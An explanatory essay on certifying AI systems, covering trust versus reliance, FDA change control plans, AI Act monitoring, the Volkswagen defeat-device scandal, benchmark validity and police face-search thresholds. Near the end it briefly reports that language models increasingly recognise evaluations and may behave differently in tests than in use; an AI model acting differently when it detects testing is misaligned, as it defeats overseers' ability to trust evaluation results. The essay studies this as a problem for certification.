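In everyday speech, people don't keep to the philosophers' distinction between trust and reliance. Viehoff (2023) notes that people say they trust Google Maps to find the fastest route, or wonder whether they can trust their phone's battery. Al's *(E)-Trust and Its Function* defends a version of the reliance-only view but mentions two related objections to it. One is that the view denies an attitude that some people really experience towards AI. The other is that people also trust other non-humans, such as animals and institutions.

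Ryan can answer the first objection by saying that any trust people feel in a machine is misplaced. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh treats the appearance as enough for a kind of "quasi-trust", which makes trust a stance the user takes rather than something the machine has to earn. This would be of little use to a certifier, because a charming program with a high error rate could inspire a lot of quasi-trust.

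Institutions are a harder case for this argument, because a hospital has no feelings, yet patients can feel betrayed by one. Ryan mentions two possible explanations. Either an organisation can itself take on commitments, or trusting it is a complicated way of trusting its members. Either explanation works for a hospital, but neither works for its software, which made no promises and has no members.

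In *Medical AI*, Mainz raises three objections to Hatherley. The first is that at least one account of trust allows medical AI to be trustworthy. The second is that trusting somebody does not in itself give that person a moral obligation. The third is that even if AI can't be trustworthy, this hardly matters, because people mostly care whether it is reliable.

The point about obligations seems correct. If a stranger silently decides to trust me to water her plants, I have no duty to do so. Hatherley partly allows for this by requiring that the patient communicate her trust and that the doctor be competent to do what she asks. The point about reliability is harder for both sides, because a patient with a suspected tumour probably wants an accurate reading above all, but she also wants somebody to tell her if the program turns out to be wrong.

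Andrea Ferrario and colleagues redefine trust so that it needs no goodwill. Zanotti and colleagues explain that Ferrario's account has two stages. At first, a radiologist relies on an X-ray program while checking its results and revising her opinion of it. When she stops collecting information about how well it works and just uses it, she has "simple trust" in it. If she also believes she is right to stop checking, she has "reflective trust".

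*Data over dialogue* (2025) objects that Ferrario and colleagues give no reason for making monitoring the difference between trust and reliance. If their definition applied to people, Stan would start to trust Jane on the day he got bored of watching her house. This strange result suggests that they have described a particular kind of reliance. Identifying that kind is still useful, because patients are at risk when a doctor stops checking too early.

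In *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, Hanhart and Zohar (2026) adopt the definition but reach nearly the opposite recommendation. They argue that if trust means relaxing the checks, teaching doctors "calibrated trust" in a program's results encourages the attitude that the teaching should guard against. They recommend that doctors trust the developer, the regulator and the hospital, where these deserve it, and keep asking whether to rely on each result.

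### Trust in AI as shorthand

Many writers who agree that machines can't be trusted still accept the phrase "trustworthy AI", because they take it to refer to people. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* calls it a metaphor for trusting those who design or use a tool. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) describes a "duality of trust", in which people rely on the technology and trust its supplier. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also includes the people who verify and evaluate a system among those being trusted. *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability* (Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues, 2026) treats trustworthiness as a property of the whole network around the system.

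Saying that we trust a thing can be shorthand for trusting the people behind it, which is harmless when everyone knows who those people are. "I trust my car" might mean that I trust the manufacturer, the mechanic or the inspector, and an owner can usually say which. But a patient who reads that a hospital uses "trustworthy AI" can't tell whom she is supposed to trust. The phrase could refer to a developer she has never heard of, or to an assessor whom the developer paid.

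Zanotti and colleagues defend the phrase "trustworthy AI" for another reason. They think people can keep one notion of trust for humans and a related one for AI, provided both involve risk, reliability and something beyond reliability. For AI, the addition would be ethical qualities such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy. They point out that accuracy falls under only one of the seven requirements in the EU's guidelines, so "reliable AI" would leave out most of what they ask for. Their example is a program that detects skin cancer very well in tests but does worse on darker skin.

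A program that often misses cancer on dark skin is unreliable for people with dark skin, and a performance certificate that reported results for each group separately would reveal this, so the example doesn't quite support the argument. Better examples would be whether patients know that a program is reading their scans and who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis, because accuracy figures don't show either.

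### What the certificate should say

If the question is only whether to rely on a system, a performance certificate is the right kind of evidence. Ryan wants to replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI", and a certifier could do this now, as long as it specified what the system was reliable at and under which conditions. Most of the technical work would still apply. The ISO/IEC definition of trustworthiness does not require goodwill, so a well-built bridge could meet it.

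If trust in people is at stake, the certificate must also cover the maker and the organisation that operates the system. This is difficult because an auditor can see that a company reported its defects last year, but not whether it did so out of concern for patients or for fear of losing its certificate. On Baier's account, a company that acts only from fear is like the sexist employer, and audits would show only that people can rely on it. The normative account is easier for certifiers to apply, because they can check whether a company made commitments, kept them and named somebody to answer for them.

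A certificate can't produce trust on request. Baier observed that most people can't accept the invitation "Trust me!" at will. *Before and beyond trust* applies this observation to companies that want access to patients' data, and recommends building enforceable grounds for reliance first and letting trust follow if it is deserved.

Hanhart and Zohar's main example, IDx-DR, can be used to compare the two kinds of certificate. The device examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised its use without a doctor reviewing the images. A clinic takes the photograph, the device determines whether the patient needs a referral, and the doctor has no practical way to check the result.

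A certificate of reliability could report the results of IDx-DR's main trial, in which the device detected 87.2% of patients with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. If a clinic screened 1,000 patients, of whom 100 had the disease, the device would miss about 13 of them and clear about 829 people, so roughly one in 65 cleared patients would have the disease. If 300 of the 1,000 had the disease, the figure would be about one in 18. The trial deliberately recruited extra patients likely to have the disease, so each clinic needs to repeat this calculation with its own numbers. It can do so if the certificate gives both rates and the test conditions, and adding the word "trust" would tell it nothing more.

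Hanhart and Zohar imagine a 58-year-old whom the device has cleared, although the photograph was barely good enough. They argue that neither the authorisation, the hospital's purchase nor the published trial entitles the doctor to rely on this result. The doctor knows the photograph was poor, and the trial average doesn't take that into account. Without that knowledge, their argument would seem too strict, since doctors prescribe drugs based on trial averages every day.

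The certificate of reliability also doesn't cover what happens if the result is wrong. Two clinics could own the same certified device. One replaces its camera when the pictures start to blur, re-examines a sample of cleared patients each year, and passes doctors' objections to the developer. The other does none of this. A patient has good reason to trust the first clinic more, but she could learn this from a certificate only if it covered the operator. The developer matters too, because IDx-DR doesn't learn from a doctor who overrules it. Unless someone has set up a way to report the disagreement, the device will make the same mistake with the next patient.

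By Ferrario's definition, a doctor who uses IDx-DR as intended already has something like simple trust in it, even if she doesn't call it that, because she isn't checking its decisions. Someone else has to check them, and the certificate should name whoever does.

A certificate should also specify when it stops applying. The developer froze the model before authorisation, but many AI systems are retrained. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposes that a retrained system is still the same system if it does the same job, is judged by the same trustworthiness criteria and meets them at a compatible level. By this rule, a certificate could remain valid after the software changed, or lapse even though the product kept its name. The certifier would have to retest the system to find out which had happened.

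## The case for certification that continues after release

A single test before release is not enough if a certifier has to retest a system every time its maker retrains it. Some researchers and regulators think relying on such a test is the main fault of today's certificates, and they want performance measured for as long as people use the system. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, a report from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, argues that testing should move beyond "gatekeeper-style process checks" and suggests continuous monitoring of model versions. Certifiers of ISO/IEC 42001 return every year, but they check how the organisation runs its processes, not how often its AI is wrong.

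### What changes after the test

The system itself may change. The maker of the X-ray program might retrain it on new scans, fix a bug or move the threshold at which it flags a tumour, and any of these could help most patients while harming a few. In *Developing AI Trust*, an ITEA Journal article for military testers, Razin and Alexander (2024) point out that testers of older equipment could assume it would change slowly, mostly by wearing out. An AI system can quickly get better or worse.

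The inputs may change even if nobody touches the software, which is called drift. Suppose the program gets 2% of scans wrong on the hospital's old scanner but 8% on a scanner model that is new to it. Once a third of the scans come from the new machine, the overall error rate is 4%, twice the certified rate. New kinds of patient or a new disease could have the same effect.

People may also start using the system differently. A hospital might buy the program as a second reader, then let it clear scans alone at night because there are too few radiologists. The program misses as many tumours as before, but at night no radiologist checks the scans it clears.

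Standards committees can't deal with such changes by rewriting their standards each time. The European Commission asked for standards for the AI Act in May 2023, and after several missed deadlines the first one, EN 18286, became a harmonised standard 41 months later, in October 2026. By comparison, Anthropic launched its public flagship model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June 2026, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis was ranking Claude Fable 5.2 by 17 November, just over five months later.

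A good standard doesn't need rewriting for every new model. The Euro 6 emissions limits, for example, have covered many engines. But a certificate describes one version of one product. A certifier who spent six months testing Fable 5 would have finished after its successor came out.

### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device must generally get a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This process is slow for software that could improve several times a year, and it gives makers a reason to leave a mediocre version in place. The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes its future changes and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it agrees, the maker can make those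 changes without seeking another authorisation.

The FDA explained what a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The FDA's version of August 2025, which is the current one, asks for the same three parts:

1. A description of the modifications. The maker lists a limited number of specific changes. It says how often it expects to make them, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every customer will get the same ones.
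2. A modification protocol. This covers how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. The maker keeps the test data separate from the training data and sets the pass mark in advance. If a change fails, the maker records the failure and does not release it.
3. An impact assessment. The maker sets out the benefits and risks of the changes and how it will reduce the risks.

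The protocol should compare each new version with the original device as well as with the previous version. Otherwise each update could make the program worse by an amount small enough to pass, until it was much worse than the version the FDA had reviewed.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is close to the X-ray program. The software looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays and moves the worrying images up the radiologist's queue. Its plan lets the maker retrain it to find more of the misplaced tubes and extend it to other X-ray machines. The maker then also trains it to spot collapsed lungs, and this feature needs a new submission even though it is just as accurate, because the plan didn't mention it. In another example, a maker carries out a retraining that its plan allows, but needs a new submission because it has to judge the results against a different reference standard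 from the one in the protocol.

The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan is, and a maker that departs from its plan can face seizure of the product or a court injunction.

Fibresolve, made by the American company IMVARIA, is a real product that has been through this process. It analyses CT scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease that is hard to tell apart from about 200 others. Version 1 used only the scan. Under its plan, IMVARIA added a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and kept version 1 for patients without those details. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for IMVARIA, ran both versions on the same 300 patients.

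| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Identified, of 83 patients with the disease** | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| **Correctly ruled out, of 217 without it** | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |

The plan required evidence that version 2 was less than ten percentage points worse on either measure. For patients with the disease, the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better, so version 2 passed comfortably. The three extra cases it found among these 83 patients could easily be due to chance, and Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues do not claim that the difference is statistically significant. The test showed that the update had not made the program much worse, but not that it had helped. Ten points is also a generous margin for a program that originally found only 41% of cases.

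The advantage of reusing the same patients is that any difference in results must come from the software. But Nessler and colleagues reject fixed test sets for certification, and this case shows why. IMVARIA kept these patients out of its training data, but it already knew how version 1 had done on them. If it tests versions 3, 4 and 5 on the same 300 people, it will gradually learn what does well on that group in particular.

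Few makers used predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) at first. Of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (17%) had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. More countries may follow, since an international forum of medical device regulators has finalised a document on how its members could adopt such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

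### Substantial modifications and monitoring under the AI Act

The AI Act similarly requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after its sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. A hospital that substantially modifies a system takes over the provider's duties.

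The table applies both sets of rules to the X-ray program. It leaves aside the EU's separate rules on changing medical devices.

| What happens | United States | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| **The maker retrains the program as planned and it passes** | No new submission | No new assessment |
| **The maker adds detection of collapsed lungs, which it had not planned** | New submission | New assessment, because the purpose has changed |
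| **An unplanned update pushes accuracy below an appropriate level** | New submission | New assessment, because the program no longer complies |
| **The hospital buys a new scanner and errors double** | No change to the program, so no submission | No change to the program, so no new assessment |

In the last row, patients are worse off but the maker has done nothing that would trigger a review, so somebody has to notice the problem. *From Bench to Bedside* reports that a 2025 draft guidance from the US FDA discusses plans for detecting drift in use. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, following a written plan, and to check that the system still complies. The Act also requires organisations that use the system to monitor it according to the provider's instructions and report problems.

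Article 73 adds a duty to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must normally report within 15 days of learning of the incident, within 10 if someone has died, and within 2 for a serious disruption of infrastructure. For medical devices, most reports go through the existing device rules instead. The EU's postponement of the high-risk rules also delays these duties.

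Incident reports work best for failures that somebody recognises. An employer will know if a robot injures a worker. If a CV-sorting program starts rejecting more well-qualified women, that may well breach equality law and therefore be a serious incident. But each woman sees only her own rejection, so only someone who compares the figures for men and women would find the problem.

### Permissions that widen with evidence

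The FDA's plans and the AI Act both begin with a product that is ready for its whole intended use. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) instead proposes certifying a drone or a self-driving car for a short list of permitted uses, each tied to a context, and revising the list as evidence comes in. Delivering parcels in a suburb and delivering them in a city centre would be separate entries. The paper compares this to how the FDA approves a drug for a narrow use and only later for wider ones.

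Their scheme has three stages, and a system can move back as well as forward between them. In early-phase testing, engineers build a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings and look for problems before they build anything expensive. In transitional testing, they run the system in realistic but closely controlled conditions and deliberately look for situations where it fails. In confirmatory testing, people use the system for its permitted purposes while engineers watch it closely, relaxing their oversight as they learn how it behaves.

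Bakirtzis and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery drone that shares an area with a delivery robot on the ground. If the drone loses its radio connection, it must land where it is. The danger is that it lands on the robot. Two probabilities are unknown at the start: p₁, the chance that the drone loses its connection, and p₂, the chance that it reconnects after landing. The drone completes its mission if it satisfies

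¬Crash U Goal

which means "no crash until it reaches the goal". For any values of p₁ and p₂, a computer can find the drone's best strategy and calculate how often that strategy succeeds.

The designers at first assume that the two probabilities are equal, and the model gives a success rate of at least about 93%. If later tests show that they differ, the designers run the model again with separate values. A regulator could then permit flights only where p₁ is at most 0.15. A suburb might meet that limit while a city centre, with its concrete buildings, does not. To fly in the city centre too, the company could fit a better radio or pay for more signal towers. It could also have the drone land only on certain roofs, which the robot can't reach. The drone would then avoid a crash whatever the values of p₁ and p₂, but it might have to wait so long for the robot to move that its battery ran low.

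These figures come from a simple grid with one drone and one robot, so they illustrate the method rather than the safety of real drones. Few regulators would accept a drone that failed on 7% of its trips. The method is useful because the permission depends on something measurable, and the company knows what it would have to change to be allowed to do more.

Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth*, add that regulators should be able to narrow or withdraw permissions if performance worsens or new risks appear. They warn that a policy of "deploy and monitor" is "a recipe for repeated failures", and admit that doing better will take substantial advances in modelling and simulation. Experience in an easy setting may reveal little about a harder one. A thousand safe flights over farmland don't show how often the drone will lose its signal between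 office blocks, and five years as a second reader wouldn't prove that the X-ray program could safely clear patients alone.

### How quickly a monitor would notice

Suppose the certificate gives the X-ray program an error rate of 2%. The hospitals that use it check 500 randomly chosen scans a week against the right answer. If nothing has changed, they will find ten errors in an average week, with a standard deviation of

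√(500 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 3.1

so 12 or 13 errors in one week mean very little. The hospitals need to choose a number that sets off an alarm. The binomial distribution gives the probability of any number of errors if each scan has the same chance of being wrong. The table uses it to compare three possible alarms.

| Alarm at | False alarms while the rate is still 2% | Chance of an alarm each week after a rise to 4% | Average wait for the alarm |
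|---|---|---|---|
| **16 errors or more** | One every 21 weeks | 85% | 1.2 weeks |
| **18 errors or more** | One every 75 weeks | 71% | 1.4 weeks |
| **20 errors or more** | One every 320 weeks | 53% | 1.9 weeks |

An alarm at 18 errors looks like a reasonable compromise. The chance of a false alarm is 1.3% in any week, and the chance of missing a doubled error rate for three weeks is only 2.5%. If the program reads 5,000 scans a week in all, a doubled error rate will produce about 140 extra errors before the alarm goes off.

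Smaller changes take longer to find. If the error rate rose to 3%, the alarm would take four weeks on average. A single hospital that checked only 50 scans a week would need ten weeks to collect 500, so even a rise to 4% would go unnoticed for about 14 weeks. A problem that affects only a small group might never show up. If 50 of the 500 scans came from children and their error rate doubled, the expected number of errors would rise from ten to eleven.

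All of this assumes that the hospitals know the right answer straight away. They may discover a missed tumour only at the patient's next scan, perhaps six months later, which would delay the alarm by as long. Having a second radiologist read the sampled scans would be quicker, but would not reveal any tumour that the radiologist also missed.

### Cost, data and the power to revoke

Checking 500 scans a week at five minutes each would take a radiologist about 42 hours, which is a full-time job. In *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers*, Aleti, Hoda and colleagues (2026) suggest having AI agents do this kind of work, at least for software that other AI agents have written. The agents would monitor the code in use, and everyone would treat the code as provisional. That might be much cheaper, but somebody would then have to measure how often the agents were wrong.

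The certifier also lacks the information it needs to check performance after release. The maker knows the program, and the hospital has the scans and the later diagnoses. Regulators evidently hadn't settled how to do this monitoring by September 2025, when, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the FDA asked the public for practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in real use, including what should trigger a reassessment.

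Continued certification is harder when a medical chatbot runs on another company's general-purpose model, since that company may change the model for reasons unrelated to medicine. The FDA (2026) has asked for views on monitoring devices that use generative AI, and the law firm Katten notes that monitoring may have to cover the underlying model too. There are no rules on this yet. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the FDA's paper is a list of 26 questions rather than draft guidance.

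Monitoring can also threaten privacy. To check whether the program missed a tumour, someone has to link a patient's scan to her later medical record. To check whether it misses more tumours in some groups, they also need her age, sex and ethnicity. Hospitals could count the misses themselves and send the certifier only weekly totals, which would protect patients quite well, but the certifier would have to trust those totals. Figures for each group from before release are also often missing. Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, only 26 had public summaries that reported race or ethnicity, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether a gap between groups was new.

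Finally, someone has to decide what to do when the alarm goes off. The maker will want to wait for more data, and a certifier paid by the maker may be tempted to agree. A hospital that has come to depend on the program can't easily switch it off. With the alarm set at 18 errors, the maker will sometimes be right that it is false.

The best time to set the rule for responding to alarms is before release, when nobody knows whom it will hurt. The certificate could require a radiologist to read every scan after one alarm, and it could lapse automatically after two in a row. Two false alarms in a row would happen less than once a century on average, and a program with a 4% error rate would lose its certificate after about three and a half weeks. In its guidance, the FDA similarly asks makers whether they have criteria for returning to an earlier version.

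### Whose trust to measure

Even if the hospitals solved all these problems and published a new error rate every Monday, they would know how well the program was working but not whether people had adjusted their trust in it to match. For example, a radiologist who stopped checking the program's results last year may not read the new figures.

Razin and Alexander accept this and conclude that testers should measure trust as well as performance. They argue that trust depends on the person and the situation as well as the system, so testers need to assess it more than once and separately for different groups. An operator needs to know what a system can do and when to expect it to fail. A regulator may want to see how it works inside, and the public may care most about whether it is fair.

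Razin and Alexander's main example is the Patriot, an American missile defence system. In the Iraq war of 2003 it intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged, so anyone monitoring its interceptions would have reported a perfect record. It also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. The operators had time to see that the targets were not missiles and to stop the attacks, but the army had trained them to trust the system rather than question it. Before the war, testers had run hundreds of simulated aircraft flights, far fewer than the tens of thousands of missions that friendly aircraft flew during it. Razin and Alexander stress that there were many causes and claim only that better-calibrated trust might have helped.

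Razin and Alexander recommend measuring trust through both surveys and behaviour, because people are not always aware of how much they trust a machine. A hospital could do this fairly cheaply by asking radiologists a few questions each month about how far they trust the program and recording how often they overrule it. If the program's error rate doubled and the radiologists overruled it no more often than before, the hospital would know that the certificate's weekly update was not reaching them.

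The evidence would also have to suit each task. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) proposes grading what is known about a system from 1 to 4 on five subjects, including performance, security and usability, separately for each task. A nuclear analyst and a curious student could ask the same chatbot the same question and need it to have very different grades. A high grade for performance means that people know how well the system works, even if it works badly. That is sensible for calibration, but a hurried buyer would probably think it meant the system works well.

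Measuring trust does not by itself make that trust more accurate. It is also easier in an army, which can question and retrain its operators, than among the public. Patients who have never heard of the X-ray program can at most say whether they trust the hospital, and a change in the program's error rate would probably not change their answers unless someone told them.

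## Does a passed test predict behaviour in use?

A hospital needs to know how an X-ray program will perform on its own patients, but certification is based on results from other patients. Supporters of performance certification expect a good test to give a close estimate. Those who want certification to continue after release doubt that the result will hold for long, and writers who see trust as social think that testing one component misses most of what matters. Even philosophers who would settle for "reliable AI" need tests that predict behaviour in use. Carmakers have taken government emissions tests for decades, so their record is longer than any available for AI.

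### Diesel engines in the laboratory and on the road

In the 1990s, makers of heavy diesel engines for American trucks had to keep nitrogen oxide emissions below a legal limit. The law professor Cary Coglianese describes the test in The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*. A laboratory ran each engine at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque and averaged the results. The engines passed, but once a truck had been on the open road for a while, its computer adjusted the fuel mix to suit the driver, and emissions rose.

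Coglianese and Nash report in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that these trucks emitted more than a million extra tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. The EPA sued the manufacturers in 1998. They disputed that they had installed illegal "defeat devices" but settled for $83 million.

Volkswagen's software could detect when a car was undergoing an emissions test. It turned the emission controls fully on for the test and down for normal driving. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the company later disclosed a second calibration intended to run only during certification testing. The EPA found that the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount on the road. Nearly half a million cars in the US had the software, and reportedly 11 million worldwide.

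A design standard would not have prevented this. An inspector who looked under the car would have found the emission controls in place, since the fault was in the software that ran them.

Testing cars after their sale did not reveal the problem either. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, explains that manufacturers had to test vehicles again after production, and that the EPA tested a few dozen a year in its own laboratory. Software that recognises the standard test will also recognise it when the test is repeated.

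The discovery came from a study of whether diesel cars could be clean in real driving. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to answer this question for European governments and hired West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of diesel cars on American roads. One Volkswagen exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by 5 to 20, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). A BMW met its targets, so the limit was achievable. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), who did the testing, told a conference that the project award was about $69,000. The ICCT published the results in 2014 and informed the regulators. Volkswagen at first blamed a software problem, then admitted in September 2015 that it had installed defeat devices, and a $14.7 billion judgment followed.

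Even when manufacturers don't cheat, cars pollute more on the road than in the laboratory. The research institute SEI lists engine calibration, equipment failure, poor maintenance and tampering by owners among the reasons. Dan Carder, one of the West Virginia researchers, said in a West Virginia University press release (2017) that a three- or fourfold difference over a whole trip would not surprise him. A certified figure could therefore be too low by a factor of three without anyone cheating, but a factor of 35 needs another explanation.

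Coglianese and Nash conclude that performance-based rules "can only be as effective as the tests that regulators devise". Their longer study, *The Law of the Test* (2017), argues that the main attraction of such rules, the freedom they give companies to choose how to comply, is also their weakness. A company can choose a method that passes the test but defeats the test's purpose.

A test can also fail to predict behaviour in use even when everyone complies with it. In The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, Coglianese recalls that American regulators first tested air bags with crash dummies the size of an average man. The air bags protected many people, but they also killed children and small adults in otherwise minor accidents. Regulators also required medicine bottles that children could not open. Many adults couldn't open them easily either, so they left the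 caps off.

These cases don't show how often performance standards fail, because scandals attract more study than successes do. Coglianese says that surprisingly little is known about how the standards work in practice. A performance measurement also exposed Volkswagen, in conditions the company hadn't planned for. The diesel record is therefore a much stronger argument against predictable tests than against testing in general.

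### Why an AI test can mislead

An AI test can mislead buyers even if the developer doesn't cheat. The test may measure something other than what its name suggests. Researchers use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. For example, they use GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, to measure how well language models reason, but solving the problems also takes reading comprehension and arithmetic. Models do noticeably worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because some of the original questions were in their training data.

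Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked for such problems in 445 benchmarks for language models, which they had selected from more than 46,000 papers at leading conferences. A team of 29 experts read the papers and recorded how their authors had defined, built and scored each benchmark. They found that:

- 78% defined what they were measuring, though nearly half of those definitions were contested
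- 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured it
- 31% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting
- 17% used random sampling for at least some of the questions
- 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results
- fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks

Nessler and colleagues would presumably reject most of these benchmarks as certification tests simply because they lack random sampling, but few of the benchmarks' designers were trying to certify anything. The review by Bean and colleagues covers only conference papers from 2018 to 2024, which leaves out tests that AI companies developed and released themselves, and pairs of reviewers agreed only moderately when they read the same papers. Most importantly, the review examined how researchers had built and justified their benchmarks, not whether the scores predicted how models performed in use. A badly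 justified benchmark might still predict well, but a buyer has no reason to assume so.

A test of the X-ray program could have the same fault. Suppose the certifier takes the right answers from radiologists' old reports because biopsies are harder to obtain. A score of 96% would then mean that the program agrees with the radiologists 96% of the time, and a program would lose marks for finding tumours that they missed.

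A test can also ask the right questions in the wrong proportions. Imagine that the program is right about 98% of common cases and 80% of rare ones. If 90% of the test cases are common, its score is

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 80% = 96.2%

At a specialist hospital where half of the cases are rare, its accuracy is

0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 80% = 89%

The specialist hospital gets nearly three times as many errors per scan as the certificate implies. Unlike drift, this problem exists from the first day, without any change by the maker or the hospital. If the standard requires 95% accuracy, the program meets it only where rare cases make up no more than one in six scans.

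The certifier could publish the 98% and the 80% separately, and each hospital could then calculate a figure for its own mix. That would solve much of the problem if the hospital knows its mix and if its rare cases are about as difficult as those in the test. The test would also need enough rare cases for the 80% to be reliable.

Finally, a system may behave differently in a test than in use. Language models increasingly show signs of recognising evaluations, as OpenAI reported for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

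### Police face searches at five settings

British police can search for a face from CCTV or a doorbell camera among about 19 million custody photos. They run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the search algorithm. Cognitec makes the algorithm, and the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested it.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test using photos of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, along with about 180,000 custody photos. In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photo of the volunteer, which the algorithm should have found. In another 3,914, it contained no photo of the volunteer, so any match was false. The table shows how often the algorithm found the right person in the first set of searches and how often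 it produced a false match in the second, at five match thresholds.

| Threshold | Right person found | False match, white people | False match, Asian people | False match, Black people | False match, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.90** | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **0.85** | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| **0.80** | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| **0.75** | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
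| **0.70** | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

With no threshold, this algorithm put the right person first in 99.9% of searches. At a threshold of 0.9, it made no false matches for any group but missed about 8% of the people it should have found. A salesman could truthfully quote the 99.9% and the absence of false matches together, even though they come from different settings. As in NIST's face recognition tests, the rates of false matches and misses mean little unless they are reported together.

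The bias also depends on the threshold. At 0.9 there are no false matches, but the algorithm finds 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people. At 0.8, false matches are more than 100 times as common for Black people as for white people, but this ratio is unreliable because the rate for white people is only 0.04%, with a standard error just as large. At 0.7, false matches are only about four times as common for Black people, but the gap between the two rates has grown from 5 percentage points to 39.

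The police had to choose a threshold. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced potential matches fell from 56% to 14%. Police forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the next month. The chiefs and the Home Office have refused to say which threshold is now in use. The Home Office does say that the algorithm finds the right person more than 99% of the time at the police's setting. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower.

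The laboratory results don't easily explain that fall from 56% to 14%. In the tests, even raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 reduced correct matches by only 8 percentage points. If the algorithm worked the same way in use, the police could have lost three-quarters of their matches only if most of those matches were wrong. The likelier explanation may be that pictures from real investigations are worse than the volunteers' photos, which were generally sharp and well posed, so correct matches also get lower scores. Both explanations could be true. Outsiders don't know how many of the lost matches were correct, so they can't tell whether the police lost good leads or bad ones.

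The real database is also about 100 times larger than the one in the tests, which gives the algorithm more chances to find a lookalike. But the National Physical Laboratory tested only the algorithm. In use, a trained operator and an investigating officer are supposed to check every match, and they may catch most of the mistakes. By November 2025 police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to the documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained. Lawyers at Doughty Street Chambers have since described a damages claim against Thames Valley Police over an arrest that followed a face match. The error rate of the whole process, including the human checks, remains unknown.

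The National Physical Laboratory also calculated the effect of a different mix of cases. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.7, Black women would make up 37% of the top false matches. If the people in the searches instead resembled those whom the police arrest, of whom only about 1% are Black women in that calculation, the figure would be 9%. The algorithm is the same in both cases, so a certificate that gave only one of these figures would mislead some readers.

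The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. According to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*, the replacement found every person it should have and made no false matches in any group over a range of thresholds. That is clearly better than Cognitec's result. Police searches will show whether the replacement does as well on blurred pictures.

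### Hurricane forecasts

Weather forecasting has a much better record of testing AI in use. Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center predicts where each storm's centre will be and how strong its winds will be, up to five days ahead. After the season it compares every forecast with what the storm did. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*, explain how it also calculates a "skill" score:

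skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

The baseline for a storm's track is a simple model that uses how past storms moved and where this one is heading, but no data on the current state of the atmosphere. If the baseline misses by 200 nautical miles and the forecast by 56, the skill is 72%. The center's official two-day Atlantic forecasts had that much skill in 2025.

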